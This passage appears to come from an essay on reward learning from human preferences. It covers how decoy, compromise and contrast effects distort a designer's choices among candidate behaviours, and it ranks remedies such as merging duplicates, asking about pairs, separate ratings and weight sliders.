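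The machine could perhaps show the designer the contradiction and ask her to resolve it. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment with 451 people. Participants first selected the rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. Seventy-eight percent selected independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), although 51% also selected a rule designed to be its opposite. The researchers then showed people where their choices had broken a rule they had selected. On average, people revised 21% of their violations of IIA to fit the rule, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

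So people treat violations of IIA as mistakes more often than violations of an arbitrary rule, but they leave most of their IIA violations uncorrected. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), the laboratory study that this experiment replicated, found a much higher revision rate for IIA, about 71%, but that figure came from only 35 people. A contradiction is probably more useful to the machine as a sign that a comparison is close than as something the designer will correct.

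Time to reconsider may help more. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) had people look for the cheapest petrol per litre among offers that stated a quantity and a price. Participants had an incentive to choose quickly but could change their choice for 20 seconds. In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over the competitor peaked at about 25 percentage points and was nearly gone by the end. In the second, with 198 people, the lead fell to about a third of its peak.

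Leaving each menu open for 20 seconds would take little of Alice's time. However, these offers had a correct answer that people could work out, and the decoy effect persisted when the target and competitor were equally good, as they nearly are in late menus. The second experiment also found a reversed compromise effect, with people favouring extreme offers. A machine that subtracted a standard compromise effect would have increased its error there, but a balanced set of menus would still have worked if the reversed shifts were equal.

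### Rating candidates one at a time

If Alice scores each candidate on its own, no menu of other candidates can distort her score. Scoring five candidates also yields ten pairwise differences, for about the same viewing time as one menu of five. Asking her for a price might also reduce the distortion, since *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports that context shifts people's choices more than their stated willingness to pay. But a price is a less natural answer for a video of a robot putting away dishes than for a flight.

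Scores depend on what the person saw before. *The Contrast Effect in Temporal and Probabilistic Discounting* describes how people rate a neutral item worse after a good one and better after a bad one. Shuffling the order turns much of this effect into random noise, but it doesn't change the make-up of the whole pool, which can also affect scores. In an example from *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, people find an 18-minute commute less attractive when the other commutes cluster between 10 and 13 minutes than when they cluster between 23 and 26. Many near-copies of a cheap flight could similarly make every more expensive flight look worse, so the machine should merge near-copies before asking for ratings as well.

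Telling the designer to forget a candidate may not reduce the bias. In *Out of sight, out of mind?*, items that people had been told to leave out of a judgement still produced a contrast effect on it.

Separate ratings can also hide small differences. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) lists distinction bias, the tendency for two items to look more different side by side than apart, among the effects a recommender system should model. Alice might give the same score to a robot that finishes a task in 14 seconds and one that takes 16, yet clearly prefer the faster one when she sees them together. It isn't obvious which judgement the machine should trust, since she will see only one robot after deployment. But settling a close comparison will probably take more ratings than pairwise choices.

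### Setting one weight at a time

Mindermann and colleagues introduced weight-setting questions because designers may struggle to compare candidates that differ on many features at once. The designer could set the weights with sliders that show how the behaviour changes. In simulations, these questions worked well even with a single free weight, and best when the machine optimised both the choice of feature and the values of the fixed weights. Even the most computationally demanding settings took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

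A slider has no decoy in the usual sense, but it has a middle setting, and many of its settings can produce the same behaviour. The software treated a single weight as having nine settings. If these are evenly spaced from −9 to 9 and represent the dollar penalty on an overnight flight, the five settings from −9 to 0 all book the $6 overnight flight, and the four from 2.25 to 9 all book the $8 daytime one. Suppose Alice decides only which flight she wants and then stops at any setting that books it. A learner that treats all nine settings as separate options will overestimate the log odds of the daytime flight by ln(5/4), or 0.22. With β at 0.5, that adds 45 cents to the penalty it infers. Counting settings with the same behaviour as one option removes this error.

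The pull towards the middle needs a different remedy, which is to use two sliders with different centres. Suppose Alice's true penalty is $3 and her answers drift a fifth of the way towards the centre of the slider. She would answer $3.40 on a slider from $0 to $10, and $2.40 on one from −$6 to $6. Her answer differs by $1 when the centre differs by $5, so the machine can work out that the pull is one fifth and that her true penalty is $3. Real answers are noisier, and the pull may not be the same on both sliders, but the machine can at least test whether the range affects her answers.

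### Which remedies come first?

The table orders the remedies roughly by how much of the designer's time they take, from least to most. Statistical correction takes none of her time, but it is last because it depends most on δ.

| Remedy | Cost | What it requires of δ | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging copies | A little computing | Nothing | Decoys, middle options |
| Removing dominated candidates | A few questions about signs | Nothing | Middle options |
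| Separating target and decoy | None | That the decoy attracts | Part of the decoy effect |
| Time to revise | Seconds per menu | Nothing | Shifts in near-ties |
| Pairs | More questions | Nothing | Effects of earlier questions |
| One weight at a time | More computing; a second range to check | A similar pull on both ranges | Pull towards the middle |
| Separate ratings | More answers for close comparisons | Nothing | Contrast with other items |
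| Balancing | Up to twice as many menus | Equal and opposite shifts | Half of any difference |
| Asking again | Many repeats | Nothing | Most contradictions |
| Statistical correction | No extra questions | Its size and direction | Any error in the estimate |

Merging duplicate candidates should come first, because it takes almost no effort and can prevent the largest errors. The next step is to remove dominated candidates wherever the designer can say which direction is better. For late questions, menus of two candidates are the strongest remedy for the bias. If the machine needs larger menus early on, it can balance their middle options without an estimate of how strongly Alice responds to them.
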